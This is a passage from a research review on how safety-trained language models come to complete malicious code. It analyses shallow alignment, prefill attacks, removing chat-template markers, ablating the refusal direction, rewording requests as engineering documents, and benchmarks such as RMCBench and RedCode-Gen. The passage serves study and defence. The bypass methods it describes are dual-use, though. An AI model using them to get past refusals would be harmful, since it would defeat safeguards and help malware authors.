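where m is the user's message, b and e are the markers that begin and end a turn, r₁ and r₂ are the labels for the user and the assistant, and ⊕ joins the pieces. The refusal comes straight after r₂. If x stands for that whole string and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the refusal, the training loss is

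−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the assistant's tokens count towards it. The model is therefore not trained to predict the user's turn.

The other two methods work on whole answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes answers, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation skips the scoring model and raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is the refusal.

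In standard refusal training examples, the refusal comes at the start of the answer, follows conversation markers, and responds to a plainly worded request. Training rewards the refusal without indicating which of these circumstances it should depend on. A half-written file sent to a model in completion mode can lack all three at once, so separate experiments are needed to find out which ones matter.

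### The first few tokens

Chat models open their refusals in much the same way each time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested two chat models on the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 7B chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers suspected that safety training had changed the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

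To test the idea, they needed a measure of how far two models disagree about the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions P and Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as P gives high probability to tokens that Q considers unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat model gives 96% to a refusing first token and 4% to everything else, while its base model gives 10% and 90%. The divergence is about 2.05, using natural logarithms. If further on the two models give 70% and 68% to the same token, it is about 0.001.

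Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI instruction and fed it to a chat model and its base model one token at a time. At position k they computed

D( p_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ).

In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer had started, the two models predicted its continuation similarly.

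The researchers then began the base models' answers with a refusal and let the models continue. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 68.6% of Llama 2 7B's answers and 85.4% of Gemma 7B's as harmful when they had no such opening. With five short refusal openings, the harmful share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the opening. The longest, "I apologize, but I cannot", worked best for both. Pretraining had evidently taught the base models that a text which starts by declining seldom goes on to help. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut and make a model look safe by raising the probability of a few opening words, since the base model already tends to continue a refusal.

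Neither of the main training methods discourages the shortcut. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful explanation and then refuse halfway through, so supervised fine-tuning has no such cases. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the start of a harmful answer, and training can't penalise what doesn't occur. In symbols, the probability of a harmful answer h is

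p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁).

Driving the first factor close to zero makes the product small, even if the second factor stays close to one.

The second factor matters whenever someone other than the model supplies the beginning of the answer. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers to the plain HEx-PHI instructions, but 42.1% of its answers were harmful when it was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% were when it was given forty. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested fifty recent open models and found the same weakness in every major family among them.

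A half-written program sent as a bare string resembles this situation because the model only continues existing text. The resemblance ends when a user pastes the program into a chat message. The program then comes before the assistant's marker and the model must begin its own answer, so it can again produce the opening tokens that safety training shaped.

Li and colleagues at Huawei measured how much this position matters. They tested 32 open models from thirteen families, adding the same encouraging text either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's answer. The text raised the attack success rate by an average of 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points in the message and 34.6 to 41.4 points in the answer. Shallow alignment therefore plausibly explains why a chat model drops its refusals in completion mode, but it is unlikely to explain why the model might finish a malicious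 file inside a chat.

Li and colleagues' 2026 study also limits the claim. Some of the models they tested can write out their reasoning before answering, which gave partial protection. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave no harmful answers to one standard set of requests when it reasoned at length, even with its answer begun for it, but gave them to 35.2% of the requests when it skipped the reasoning. Commercial models varied widely. The rate of harmful answers rose from under 2% to over 75% for two Gemini 3 models, but only from 1.92% to 3.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose interface at the time let callers begin the answer. A service can also filter requests or answers outside the model, as Li and colleagues observed with Grok 4.1 Fast, so a low rate for a hosted model doesn't prove that its training goes deeper.

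Refusal training can also reach past the first few tokens of an answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the training cases the refusal came at the start. In the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, which trained the model to abandon an answer it had started. Harmless instructions in the training data kept its other behaviour stable. When a response already began with forty harmful tokens, the share of harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, while the model's score on a general test of answer quality fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. These examples are incoherent as prose because the refusal interrupts a sentence. That hardly matters in a chat, but in a code file the editor would insert the refusal as one more line.

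The same shallowness makes refusals easy to lose, which matters to tool makers who fine-tune a chat model for infilling. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on three harmless tasks. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after school mathematics. A Gemma chat model trained the same way stayed below 3% each time. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the predictions of the first five tokens, Llama's rate stayed at 3.2% or lower. The penalty slightly reduced performance on the summaries and queries, and reduced it somewhat more in mathematics. None of these tasks was infilling, but database queries are code, and a million infilling examples would be far more training than any of the tasks involved.

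### The conversation markers

Jiang and colleagues ran a nearly clean version of contrast B. They gave chat models the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a widely used test set, once with the usual chat template and once with all its control markers removed. They also tested some models with the simple chat format of Vicuna, an open model. The table gives the percentage of answers that a separate safety classifier labeled harmful.

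| Model | Own template | No markers | Vicuna's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | (its own) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.9 | 55.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.0 | 50.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3 | 76.9 | 77.7 |

Every model became less safe without its markers, but by very different amounts. Many of the answers that no longer contained a refusal were not harmful either. For Vicuna without markers, 90.6% of answers contained no recognisable refusal, but the classifier labelled only 40.4% of answers harmful.

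More surprisingly, the last column shows that three open models refused about as well in Vicuna's format as in their own, or better, although they had trained on other markers. Vicuna's format still separates a user from an assistant, so for these models a recognisable conversation seems to matter more than the exact tokens that mark it. GPT-3.5 is the exception, and the results don't explain why. A recognisable conversation isn't always enough, since 37.9% of Vicuna's answers were harmful in a format other than its own.

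These are models from 2023 and 2024, and the requests were sentences rather than code. A newer test is closer to how a code editor uses a model. Li and colleagues sent ordinary harmful requests to DeepSeek V3.2 through two developer features, one that fills a gap in text and one that continues an answer the caller has begun within a chat. They added no encouragement in either case. The infilling feature produced harmful answers to 40.58% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 1.73% for the chat feature. On a second set of requests, the rates were 53.50% and zero.

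The same company's model, under the same name, therefore produced harmful answers far more often through infilling than through chat. But the two features send the model different text, so the lack of a conversation and the demand to fill a gap may both have contributed. More than half of the AdvBench requests still produced nothing harmful through infilling, and the figures do not separate refusals from failed answers. The researchers also did not give the model malicious files to complete, the case that matters most for a code editor.

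A 2025 paper by Chak Tou Leong and colleagues, cited in *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026), proposes why the markers have this effect. According to its title, the safety mechanisms of aligned models "tend to be anchored in the template region", the stretch of markers between the user's request and the model's answer. This makes sense because the region is the last text the model processes before it begins to refuse or answer, and it is the same in every training example.

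Other evidence counts against a strong version of this account. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) compared how several chat models internally process harmful and normal questions, using both a general-purpose instruction template and each model's own. The pattern barely changed between templates. The paper concluded that aligned models can decide whether to refuse from the content of the instruction alone, whichever template surrounds it. Both conditions used a template, though, so the experiment is consistent with the results for Vicuna's format and doesn't cover input that contains only code.

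Base models raise a more basic difficulty because they refuse without any safety training. The 48% refusal rate in *Base LLMs refuse too* came from prompts laid out as a dialogue, and the layout strongly affects the rate. A commenter on the post tried Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text. With plain labels for a user and an assistant, it refused 13% of harmful requests. With an opening sentence that described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although in many cases it only said that it was unable to help or didn't understand. The model had not been trained to behave as that assistant, but the description was enough for it to predict what such an assistant would write.

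An, Kim and Kim (2024) support this reading in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned base models on responses alone, without the instructions, and the models still learned to refuse unsafe requests. The fine-tuning data contained no requests, so the models can't have learned from it to match dangerous requests with refusals. They presumably learned this in pretraining.

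The markers probably draw on an existing ability to refuse. They signal that an assistant is about to reply, and safety training greatly strengthens an assistant's tendency to refuse. If so, a file that contains only code will seldom lead to a refusal unless training has also tied refusal to the harmful content itself.

### The refusal direction

Researchers can look for such an attachment inside the model. As a model reads a string, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token at each of its layers. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones at a chosen layer and position, and subtracted:

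r = mean(activations, harmful) − mean(activations, harmless).

The result r is the refusal direction. An activation a can be pushed along it by adding a multiple of r. It can also lose its component in that direction, which gives

a′ = a − (a · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Adding the direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, and taking it out stopped them from refusing harmful ones. These interventions matter because they go beyond correlation. Refusal depended on a quantity that the researchers could turn up or down.

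Kissane and colleagues used the method to test whether safety training creates this mechanism or base models already have it. They computed the direction from 32 pairs of instructions in both base and chat models. Adding it to the base models' activations raised their refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%. In two of the three families, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing it nearly eliminated the base model's refusals, even when the direction came from the chat model. Chat training seems to have reinforced a mechanism that was already there. In LLaMA 1 7B, the oldest model, removing the direction did not stop refusals, and adding the base model's own direction often made it claim incompetence rather than object to the request.

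A single direction is also probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several distinct directions, each producing its own style of refusal when researchers push the model along it. The first finding still holds in a weaker form, in that a few internal quantities strongly influence whether a model declines. For code, researchers can therefore measure whether a harmful task changes those quantities as strongly when it is presented as software work as when someone asks for it outright.

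### How the request is written

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecCloak*, compared how often five open models refused different forms of request. Their 104 tasks came from RedCode-Gen, the part of the RedCode benchmark that asks for malicious programs, with thirteen from each of eight malware families. Each task appeared as a plain request and as an engineering document, both with and without the words that openly name the harm. The table gives the percentage refused.

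| Model | Plain request | Plain request, risk words removed | Document | Document, risk words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | 100.00 | 66.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 96.15 | 50.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 74.04 | 41.35 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 100.00 | 37.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100.00 | 54.81 | 8.65 | 6.73 |

Removing the risk words lowered refusals by roughly a third to two thirds, so the models rely on vocabulary to some extent. But the form of the request made a much larger difference. The models refused almost none of the documents that kept the risk words, so the words alone were rarely enough to trigger a refusal. Even Llama 2, which refused most often, turned down only nine of the 104.

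As with the missing template, the drop in refusals did not produce an equal rise in harmful programs. The automatic labels classed 53 of Mistral's 104 answers to the documents without risk words as degenerate text, four as partial and 47 as working attempts at the task. In a separate test on other models, Chen and colleagues ran the code, and a much smaller share of it completed the task than one might expect from a refusal rate near zero.

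To find out what changed inside the models, Chen and colleagues first measured the models' activations on harmless requests. They wrote 128 ordinary programming tasks and asked each model to implement, explain, review or copy a function, in several phrasings and layouts, for a total of 4,096 prompts per model. They then averaged the activations for each of the four instructions. On prompts not used to compute the averages, the nearest average identified the correct instruction between 89.94% and 98.93% of the time. They used the difference between the averages for producing code (implementing or copying) and discussing it (explaining or reviewing) as a direction for code output.

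They then placed the malicious tasks on this scale. In all five models, the engineering documents lay further towards code output than the plain requests did, by 0.12 to 0.51 on a cosine scale from −1 to 1. A second direction, which separates implementing from copying, showed no consistent shift. On harmless tasks, asking for code without an explanation moved the reading by 0.17 to 0.49, while rearranging the same task into fields moved it by at most 0.025. The scale therefore mainly measures the demand for code, and layout barely affects it.

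Chen and colleagues computed how far each group of requests was from the average harmless request. Removing the risk words from a plain request brought it closer to that average in every model. Turning the reworded request into a document then moved it further away again. For Qwen3 8B, the distances were 715 for the plain request, 447 without the risk words and 951 for the document. By this measure, the documents didn't escape refusal by looking harmless to the model. Removing the risk words and changing the form both reduce refusals, but they seem to do so in different ways.

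The researchers also ran an intervention like that of Arditi and colleagues. They computed the average difference in activations between the documents and the plain requests, then added it to the activations while the model answered plain requests that it would normally refuse. All refusals disappeared in all five models, and between 70.7% and 100% of the new answers contained code. They then repeated the test after removing the part of that difference that lay along a harmful-minus-harmless direction, which is calculated much like the refusal direction. The refusals still disappeared in Qwen2.5-Coder and Mistral, and nearly all did in Qwen3, but only a third did in Llama 3 and none in Llama 2. In the two Llama models, the document form seems to work largely by weakening the signal that normally leads to refusal. The other three models lost their refusals by some additional means.

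This evidence is only suggestive. Random pushes of the same size sometimes had a similar effect. Of eight random directions tried on Llama 3, five changed nothing and one turned 53 of 58 refusals into other answers. Pushing Qwen3 twice as hard ended every refusal but produced only degenerate text. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that the move towards code output lowers refusals when a user sends a document, because the documents differed from the plain requests in length, role and technical detail as well as in the demand for code.

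An engineering document also differs from an unfinished code file, so the study explains the gap in RMCBench only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because an unfinished program prompts a model to write code even more strongly than a document does. A chat model would probably be most likely to refuse a malicious file if the file includes an explicit statement of its purpose. Even then, refusal would be far from certain, since documents that kept the risk words were almost never refused.

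### Models that fill positions in any order

All of these results come from models that write from left to right, where an early refusal shapes everything after it. Diffusion language models instead start with a blank response and fill it in over a fixed number of steps, each of which can use the text already in place on either side. In principle they can fill any position first, which makes every answer a kind of infilling.

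Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, tested the safety of one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. They took 100 harmful questions from AdvBench and, before the model generated each response, fixed a short phrase at its start or at the 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token. GPT-4.1 then scored the finished answers for harm. A compliant phrase at the start had limited effect, because the model often soon turned to a refusal. Phrases placed later led to more harmful answers, and the harm increased with distance from the start. The model would open with a refusal, then abandon it to fit the later phrase. Safety in a left-to-right model depends mostly on the opening tokens, but in LLaDA it depended on them much less.

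Xie and colleagues nevertheless regard the architecture as an advantage for defenders, because someone who can only send messages has trouble controlling the middle of the response. The researchers used an automated search for inputs that would force a chosen phrase into the answer. It worked for 33% of questions when the phrase was to start at the first token, and for 2% when it was to start at the thirtieth. The rate fell because LLaDA, although it can fill positions in any order, filled them almost steadily from left to right on harmless and harmful requests alike.

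They therefore moved the safety training to where the attacker has least control. Their method rewards the model for placing a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens and ending the response there, so that even if the model starts to comply, it stops before revealing much. They report that this substantially lowered attack success compared with the same training aimed at the first tokens, and that the model maintained its performance on coding and mathematics tests.

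The advantage depends on Xie and colleagues' assumption that an attacker sends prompts and never touches the response. This is true in a chat but not in an editor, because in infilling the user has already fixed the code after the gap. LLaDA stopped refusing under similar conditions, when text further along was fixed and its answer had to agree with it. A diffusion model used for code completion would need safety training on gaps with fixed text on both sides. In these gaps, the harm lies in what the finished file does, and no particular position in the answer can be relied on to hold the refusal.

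## What benchmarks found when malicious code was given as a file to finish

The first language models for code only did completion. OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, its early code model, introduced HumanEval, a test that gives a model the first line of a function and a description of its purpose, then checks whether the code it writes works. *RMCBench* points out that HumanEval and its successors measure the quality of generated code and do not cover malicious code. Developers had not trained these early models to refuse, so a refusal rate would have meant little.

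In the later paper *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the MalwareBench collection and tested 29 models on it. One was CodeGen-Multi, a 350-million-parameter model that predates ChatGPT and had no refusal training. The researchers counted 210 of its answers to 320 plain requests (65.63%) as refusals. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which does have refusal training, refused only 53.75%.

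The small model, CodeGen-Multi, was probably incompetent rather than cautious. Li and colleagues scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 4 for complete harmful code, with 1 for an irrelevant answer. CodeGen-Multi averaged 0.52 overall and about 1.5 without the refusals, so at least half of the answers that weren't refusals must have been irrelevant. In the paper's example, the model answered a request about redirecting web traffic with an unrelated function for reading a dictionary from a file.

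The judges' scores also differed widely for CodeGen-Multi. Three language models scored the same answers to disguised versions of the requests. GPT-4o classified 42.95% of CodeGen-Multi's answers as refusals, Llama 3.3 70B 39.57%, and GPT-4o-mini 81.19%. The three scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which declines in clear sentences, were closer together, ranging from 56.73% to 68.72%. All of these requests were also written as sentences, which completion-only models did not learn to continue. The early models are therefore a poor baseline for refusals, and the more useful comparison is with chat models that receive a plain request.

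### Plain requests in a chat

MalwareBench supplies that comparison. Experts wrote its 320 requests by hand, covering six kinds of harm and five operating systems, and every one asks for a program. The models refused 60.93% of them on average. Li and colleagues give individual results for twelve of the 29 models, and these vary widely:

| Model | Plain requests refused (%) |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama 70B Instruct | 89.69 |
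| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.25 |
| Qwen-Coder-Turbo | 73.44 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 70.31 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Instruct | 69.69 |
| GPT-4o, in a version labelled "nosafe" | 68.44 |
| CodeGen-Multi 350M | 65.63 |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 54.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.38 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 53.75 |
| Mistral Large | 32.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 25.31 |

Even without a file to complete, chat models complied with about four in ten requests for malicious code. A model like Llama 3.3 70B, which answered three quarters of the plain requests, has little room to comply more often when the same task is given as code.

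The models refused 66.70% of requests that described particular features or weaknesses, and 47.49% of requests that named only a general kind of malicious behaviour. Refusal also varied with the kind of harm: on the disguised versions, the average rate was 71.44% for denial-of-service tools, which overload a server, and 37.82% for programs that steal information. The same models could therefore have different average refusal rates on two collections with different mixtures of malware.

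GPT-4o's agreement figure of about 80% is for judging the quality of answers. On the simpler question of whether an answer was a refusal, it agreed with the experts on 89.67% of 300 responses.

### Real malicious files with a piece missing

*RMCBench* starts from the code in 392 GitHub malware repositories, each with at least 200 stars. ChatGPT-3.5 summarised what the code did, and two of the researchers checked the summaries and removed irrelevant and duplicate ones. This left 182 requests in ordinary language. Of these, 80 contain an explicit malicious keyword, such as the name of a type of attack, and 102 describe the behaviour without one. Another 100 prompts combine such a description with text meant to get past refusals.

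For the tasks that contain code, the researchers kept only self-contained source files, which left 91 files. Each became a translation task, in which the model has to rewrite the program in another programming language. There are 100 completion tasks, of two types:

- Eighty use a malicious file with a piece missing. Depending on the file, the researchers removed a whole function, a block of lines or the end of a line. The missing piece averaged 3.8 lines and never exceeded 17. They left a comment describing it and made sure that the rest of the file still showed enough of its malicious purpose.
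- Twenty give only a function's signature, which is the line that names the function and its inputs, and a one-line description. The model writes the rest.

The researchers sent these 473 prompts to 11 instruction-tuned models and collected 5,203 answers. They formatted the prompts for each open model with its own chat template, so a completion task reached the model as a message containing a file with a marked gap and an instruction to complete it (contrast C).

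The table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Task | Prompts | Answers from 11 models | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a malicious keyword | 80 | 880 | 535 | 60.80% |
| Request without a malicious keyword | 102 | 1,122 | 319 | 28.43% |
| Request with text meant to get past refusals | 100 | 1,100 | 398 | 36.18% |
| File to complete | 100 | 1,100 | 169 | 15.36% |
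| File to translate | 91 | 1,001 | 73 | 7.29% |

The headline refusal rates, 40.36% for requests in words and 11.52% for code, don't show the largest difference in this table. Dropping the keywords from a request lowered refusals by about 32 percentage points, and moving from a request without keywords to a file lowered them by another 13. The first change involves no code, so much of the gap between an openly worded request and a file to finish may come from how plainly the request states its purpose. The files might contain keywords in their comments or function names, but the benchmark doesn't sort them by whether they do.

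In the third row, text designed to prevent refusals produced more of them than the plain descriptions did. The text came from a public collection written mainly for ChatGPT. It worked on ChatGPT-3.5, whose refusal rate fell from 22.55% to 4%, but Llama 3 8B's rate rose from 28.43% to 69%. Some models presumably learned to recognise such text as a warning sign, which an ordinary unfinished file would not contain.

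Refusal rates also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the rates in per cent. There were 100 completion tasks, so each figure in the completion column is also the number of tasks refused.

| Model | Request with keyword | Request without keyword | Completion | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 75.00 | 36.27 | 38 | 28.57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.25 | 28.43 | 35 | 13.19 |
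| Llama 2 13B | 88.75 | 69.61 | 28 | 9.89 |
| Llama 2 7B | 82.50 | 43.14 | 23 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 81.25 | 44.12 | 14 | 9.89 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 75.00 | 35.29 | 13 | 4.40 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 78.75 | 18.63 | 7 | 1.10 |
| Vicuna 7B | 11.25 | 1.96 | 6 | 1.10 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 70.00 | 22.55 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 6.25 | 3.92 | 1 | 1.10 |
| Zephyr 7B | 23.75 | 8.82 | 0 | 9.89 |

Vicuna, Tulu and Zephyr seldom refused anything, so their results show little about the effect of presenting malicious code as a file to finish. The other eight models had clearly learned to refuse malicious code in some form. They refused 78% of requests with keywords and 37% of requests without them. When given a file to finish, they refused 20% of the time, roughly half the rate for requests without keywords.

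The drop did not occur in all eight models. Llama 3 8B refused 35 of 100 completions and 29 of 102 requests without keywords, and MPT 7B refused the two kinds of task at almost the same rate. Llama 2 13B, the most cautious model with requests in words, refused 69.61% of those requests but 28% of completions. Chat models can evidently refuse to complete malicious code, but how often they refuse requests in words doesn't predict how often they will refuse completions.

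More surprisingly, the models refused to translate malicious code about half as often as they refused to complete it. Both tasks show the model real malicious code in a chat, and translation usually shows more of it because nothing is missing. If malicious code alone triggered refusal, the models should have refused translation more often. One possible reason for the difference is that most completion tasks include a comment describing what the missing code does, and the twenty signature tasks are close to ordinary requests, while translation adds no such description. That would fit the evidence that refusal depends heavily on wording. But *RMCBench* reports only one completion figure for each model, without separating the signature tasks from the files, or missing functions from missing blocks and lines. Its results therefore can't settle whether the descriptions explain the difference,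 or whether the amount of missing code matters.

### What counted as a harmful completion

ChatGPT-4 sorted the 1,100 completion answers into 169 refusals, 894 harmful answers and 37 unclear ones. Two researchers checked its labels on a sample of 269 answers from all the tasks. Of the 65 answers it had labelled as refusals, 60 were genuine, so the refusal rates above are fairly reliable and, if anything, slightly too high. ChatGPT-4 did much worse on unclear answers. The researchers judged 38 answers in the sample to be unclear, mostly nonsensical code fragments, and ChatGPT-4 had labelled 27 of them harmful.

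The harmful label was also broad. The judge had instructions to count any completion as harmful, even a harmless snippet, because the snippet and the rest of the file together form a malicious program. This is a reasonable test of whether a model declines, but a weaker measure of danger. A person who pastes in a malicious file with four lines missing already has most of the program, and the whole file was publicly available on GitHub. No one ran the completed programs either. The 81.27% of answers labelled harmful therefore measures how readily the models cooperated, and they probably gave much less practical help than that figure suggests. The twenty signature tasks are the exception, because the model had to write nearly all of the code.

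### Length, language and type of model

*RMCBench* concludes that longer inputs weaken refusal, and suggests that a long stretch of code takes up a model's attention. This claim is plausible, but the published numbers don't support it. They appear as percentages for each range of input length, and the percentages for completion add up to 100. They match a breakdown of the 169 refusals exactly:

| Input length in tokens | Share of completion refusals | Refusals |
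|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | 65.68% | 111 |
| 500–1,000 | 24.26% | 41 |
| 1,000–1,500 | 5.92% | 10 |
| 1,500–2,000 | 2.37% | 4 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 1.78% | 3 |
| Over 2,500 | 0.00% | 0 |

Most refusals came from short inputs, but this would also happen if most inputs were short. The comparison omits the number of prompts in each length range, which is needed to calculate refusal rates. For translation, however, the paper reports that inputs of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens made up 12% of the data and 22.22% of refusals, while those of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens made up 5% of the data and 9.72% of refusals. The models therefore refused these longer inputs about twice as often as the average translation task. The paper treats these results as possibly due to chance, and the groups are small, but they are some evidence against its conclusion.

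The refusal rate also varied with the file's programming language, from 15.82% for Python to 4.33% for Go and zero for Bash, which is used for command-line scripts on Linux. The researchers suggest that models have seen more Python in training and so recognise malicious intent in it more easily. The kinds of malware in the benchmark may also differ between languages, and the benchmark does not separate the two explanations.

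Over all the tasks, Llama 2 13B refused 48.84% of prompts, while CodeLlama 13B, which Meta built by training Llama 2 further on code, refused 30.66%. On completion tasks, they refused 28% and 7% respectively. Extra training on code may therefore weaken refusal on completion tasks, where it is most needed, though this compares only one pair of models. However, DeepSeek-Coder 7B, also a specialised coding model, had the second-highest overall refusal rate, and in MalwareBench code models refused 70.56% of plain requests, compared with 51.19% for general models.

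The researchers also recommend larger models, because Llama 2 13B refused more than Llama 2 7B and ChatGPT-4 refused more than ChatGPT-3.5. The MalwareBench results don't consistently support this. CodeLlama 70B refused far more plain requests than CodeLlama 7B, but Llama 3.3 70B refused less than half as many as the older Llama 3 8B. The amount and kind of safety training probably affect refusal more than model size does.

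*RMCBench* suggests that the results on code are weak because the common datasets for teaching models to refuse consist almost entirely of natural language and contain little malicious code. Models trained on them get practice at recognising harmful sentences but almost none at recognising harmful files.

### A function name and a description

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes 160 completion tasks called RedCode-Gen, 20 for each of eight categories of malware. They use HumanEval's format, in which the model receives a Python function's signature and its docstring, a description in ordinary language placed inside the function. GPT-4 drafted the tasks from real samples and human descriptions, and the researchers checked every batch. Unlike most tasks in *RMCBench*, these tasks give the model hardly any code to finish, and the docstring spells out the harmful parts.

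The researchers tested nine models, both on their own and as simple coding agents that could compile their code, see a judge's score and comments, and revise. GPT-4 judged whether the code contained everything the docstring described. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Refused, alone | Correct, alone | Refused, as agent | Correct, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 98.9 | 1.3 | 96.9 | 3.1 |
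| GPT-3.5 | 87.5 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.9 | 16.9 | 56.7 | 20.7 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.0 | 42.0 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 30.6 | 49.4 | 19.4 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1 | 46.3 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 19.4 | 69.4 | 18.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4 | 13.8 | 65.0 | 11.3 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 11.3 | 49.4 | 1.3 | 79.4 |

Guo and colleagues call the first group "base LLMs", meaning models without agent software. The group includes chat models such as GPT-4 and Claude Opus, so these results don't show how models without chat training behave.

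Six of the nine models refused 40% of the tasks or fewer. The researchers note that most of the models had rejected requests for malware in earlier safety tests, and suggest that safety training covers code inputs less thoroughly. They did not test the same tasks as plain requests. The *SpecCloak* study, which compared requests with engineering documents, gave models 104 RedCode-Gen tasks as plain requests. Llama 2 7B Chat refused all of them and Mistral 7B Instruct refused 74.04%. When RedCode-Gen tasks were presented as functions to complete, Llama 2 7B refused 61.9% and Mistral 7B refused 23.1%. The two studies used different judges and may have used different versions of Mistral, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a drop of 38 to 51 percentage points.

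Guo and colleagues also suggest that the detail in each docstring lowers refusals. MalwareBench found that models refused detailed requests more often, so detail alone is unlikely to be the cause. But a detailed docstring makes the task look more like ordinary programming, so detail might lower refusals when it is given in that form.

Claude Opus, an important exception, refused almost every task, which shows that a model can refuse malicious code in this format. But RedCode-Gen contains no harmless functions for comparison, so the result can't show whether Claude Opus distinguished malware from ordinary code or would also have refused harmless code that resembled it. The same question applies to GPT-3.5's 87.5% refusal rate, especially as ChatGPT-3.5 refused only four of the 100 completion tasks in *RMCBench*.

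Every model refused less often when working as an agent, and the share of correct programs rose, from 49.4% to 79.4% for DeepSeek-Coder. Mistral stopped refusing altogether. The agent setup gives a model several attempts and tells it how the judge scored the last one, so a model that refused at first had more chances to comply. The lower refusal rates may come more from these repeated attempts than from any effect of tools on caution.

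VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products, gave much lower figures, flagging at most 4.4% of the programs from models working alone and 5.6% of those from agents. Guo and colleagues infer a large gap between these programs and malware written by people. But antivirus products are best at recognising code they have seen before, so newly written malware could pass the scan and still work. GPT-4's judgement of correctness can err in the other direction, because a program can contain every described component and do no damage when it runs.

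The RedCode paper also reports that models with better general coding ability tended to write better malware, with a correlation of 0.448 between HumanEval scores and accuracy on RedCode-Gen. With nine models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. It also mixes ability with willingness to comply, since Claude Opus codes well but scored almost zero because it refused. Among models that comply, ability very likely determines how useful the malicious code is, as CodeGen-Multi's irrelevant answers also suggest.

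### Explaining malware and writing it

The comparisons so far all involve requests for code, but many safety tests also include requests for information. In the unpublished benchmark by Young and Moody, thirteen coding models refused requests for code 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points less often than matching requests for information.

If the models refused close to 100% of requests for information, the one with the smallest gap still refused about 95% of requests for code, and the one with the largest gap refused fewer than 30%. MalwareBench found roughly the same spread with plain requests, though for a different set of models. A coding model can therefore look very safe in a general test and still write most of the malware that users ask for, even without an unfinished file to complete.

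This evidence needs caution because Young and Moody describe the benchmark only briefly, as companion work to their review, and give no table of results for each model. They use it to argue that a refusal rate measured on a mix of the two kinds of prompt combines two different behaviours. Five judge models from five companies labelled the prompts in their related dataset as asking for code or knowledge, which would help other researchers separate the two.

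The gap cannot explain the low completion figures in *RMCBench*, because the benchmark's natural-language requests and its unfinished files both require the model to write code. It is more of a problem when comparing those figures with a chat model's score on a general safety test such as AdvBench.

### Calls in the native infilling format

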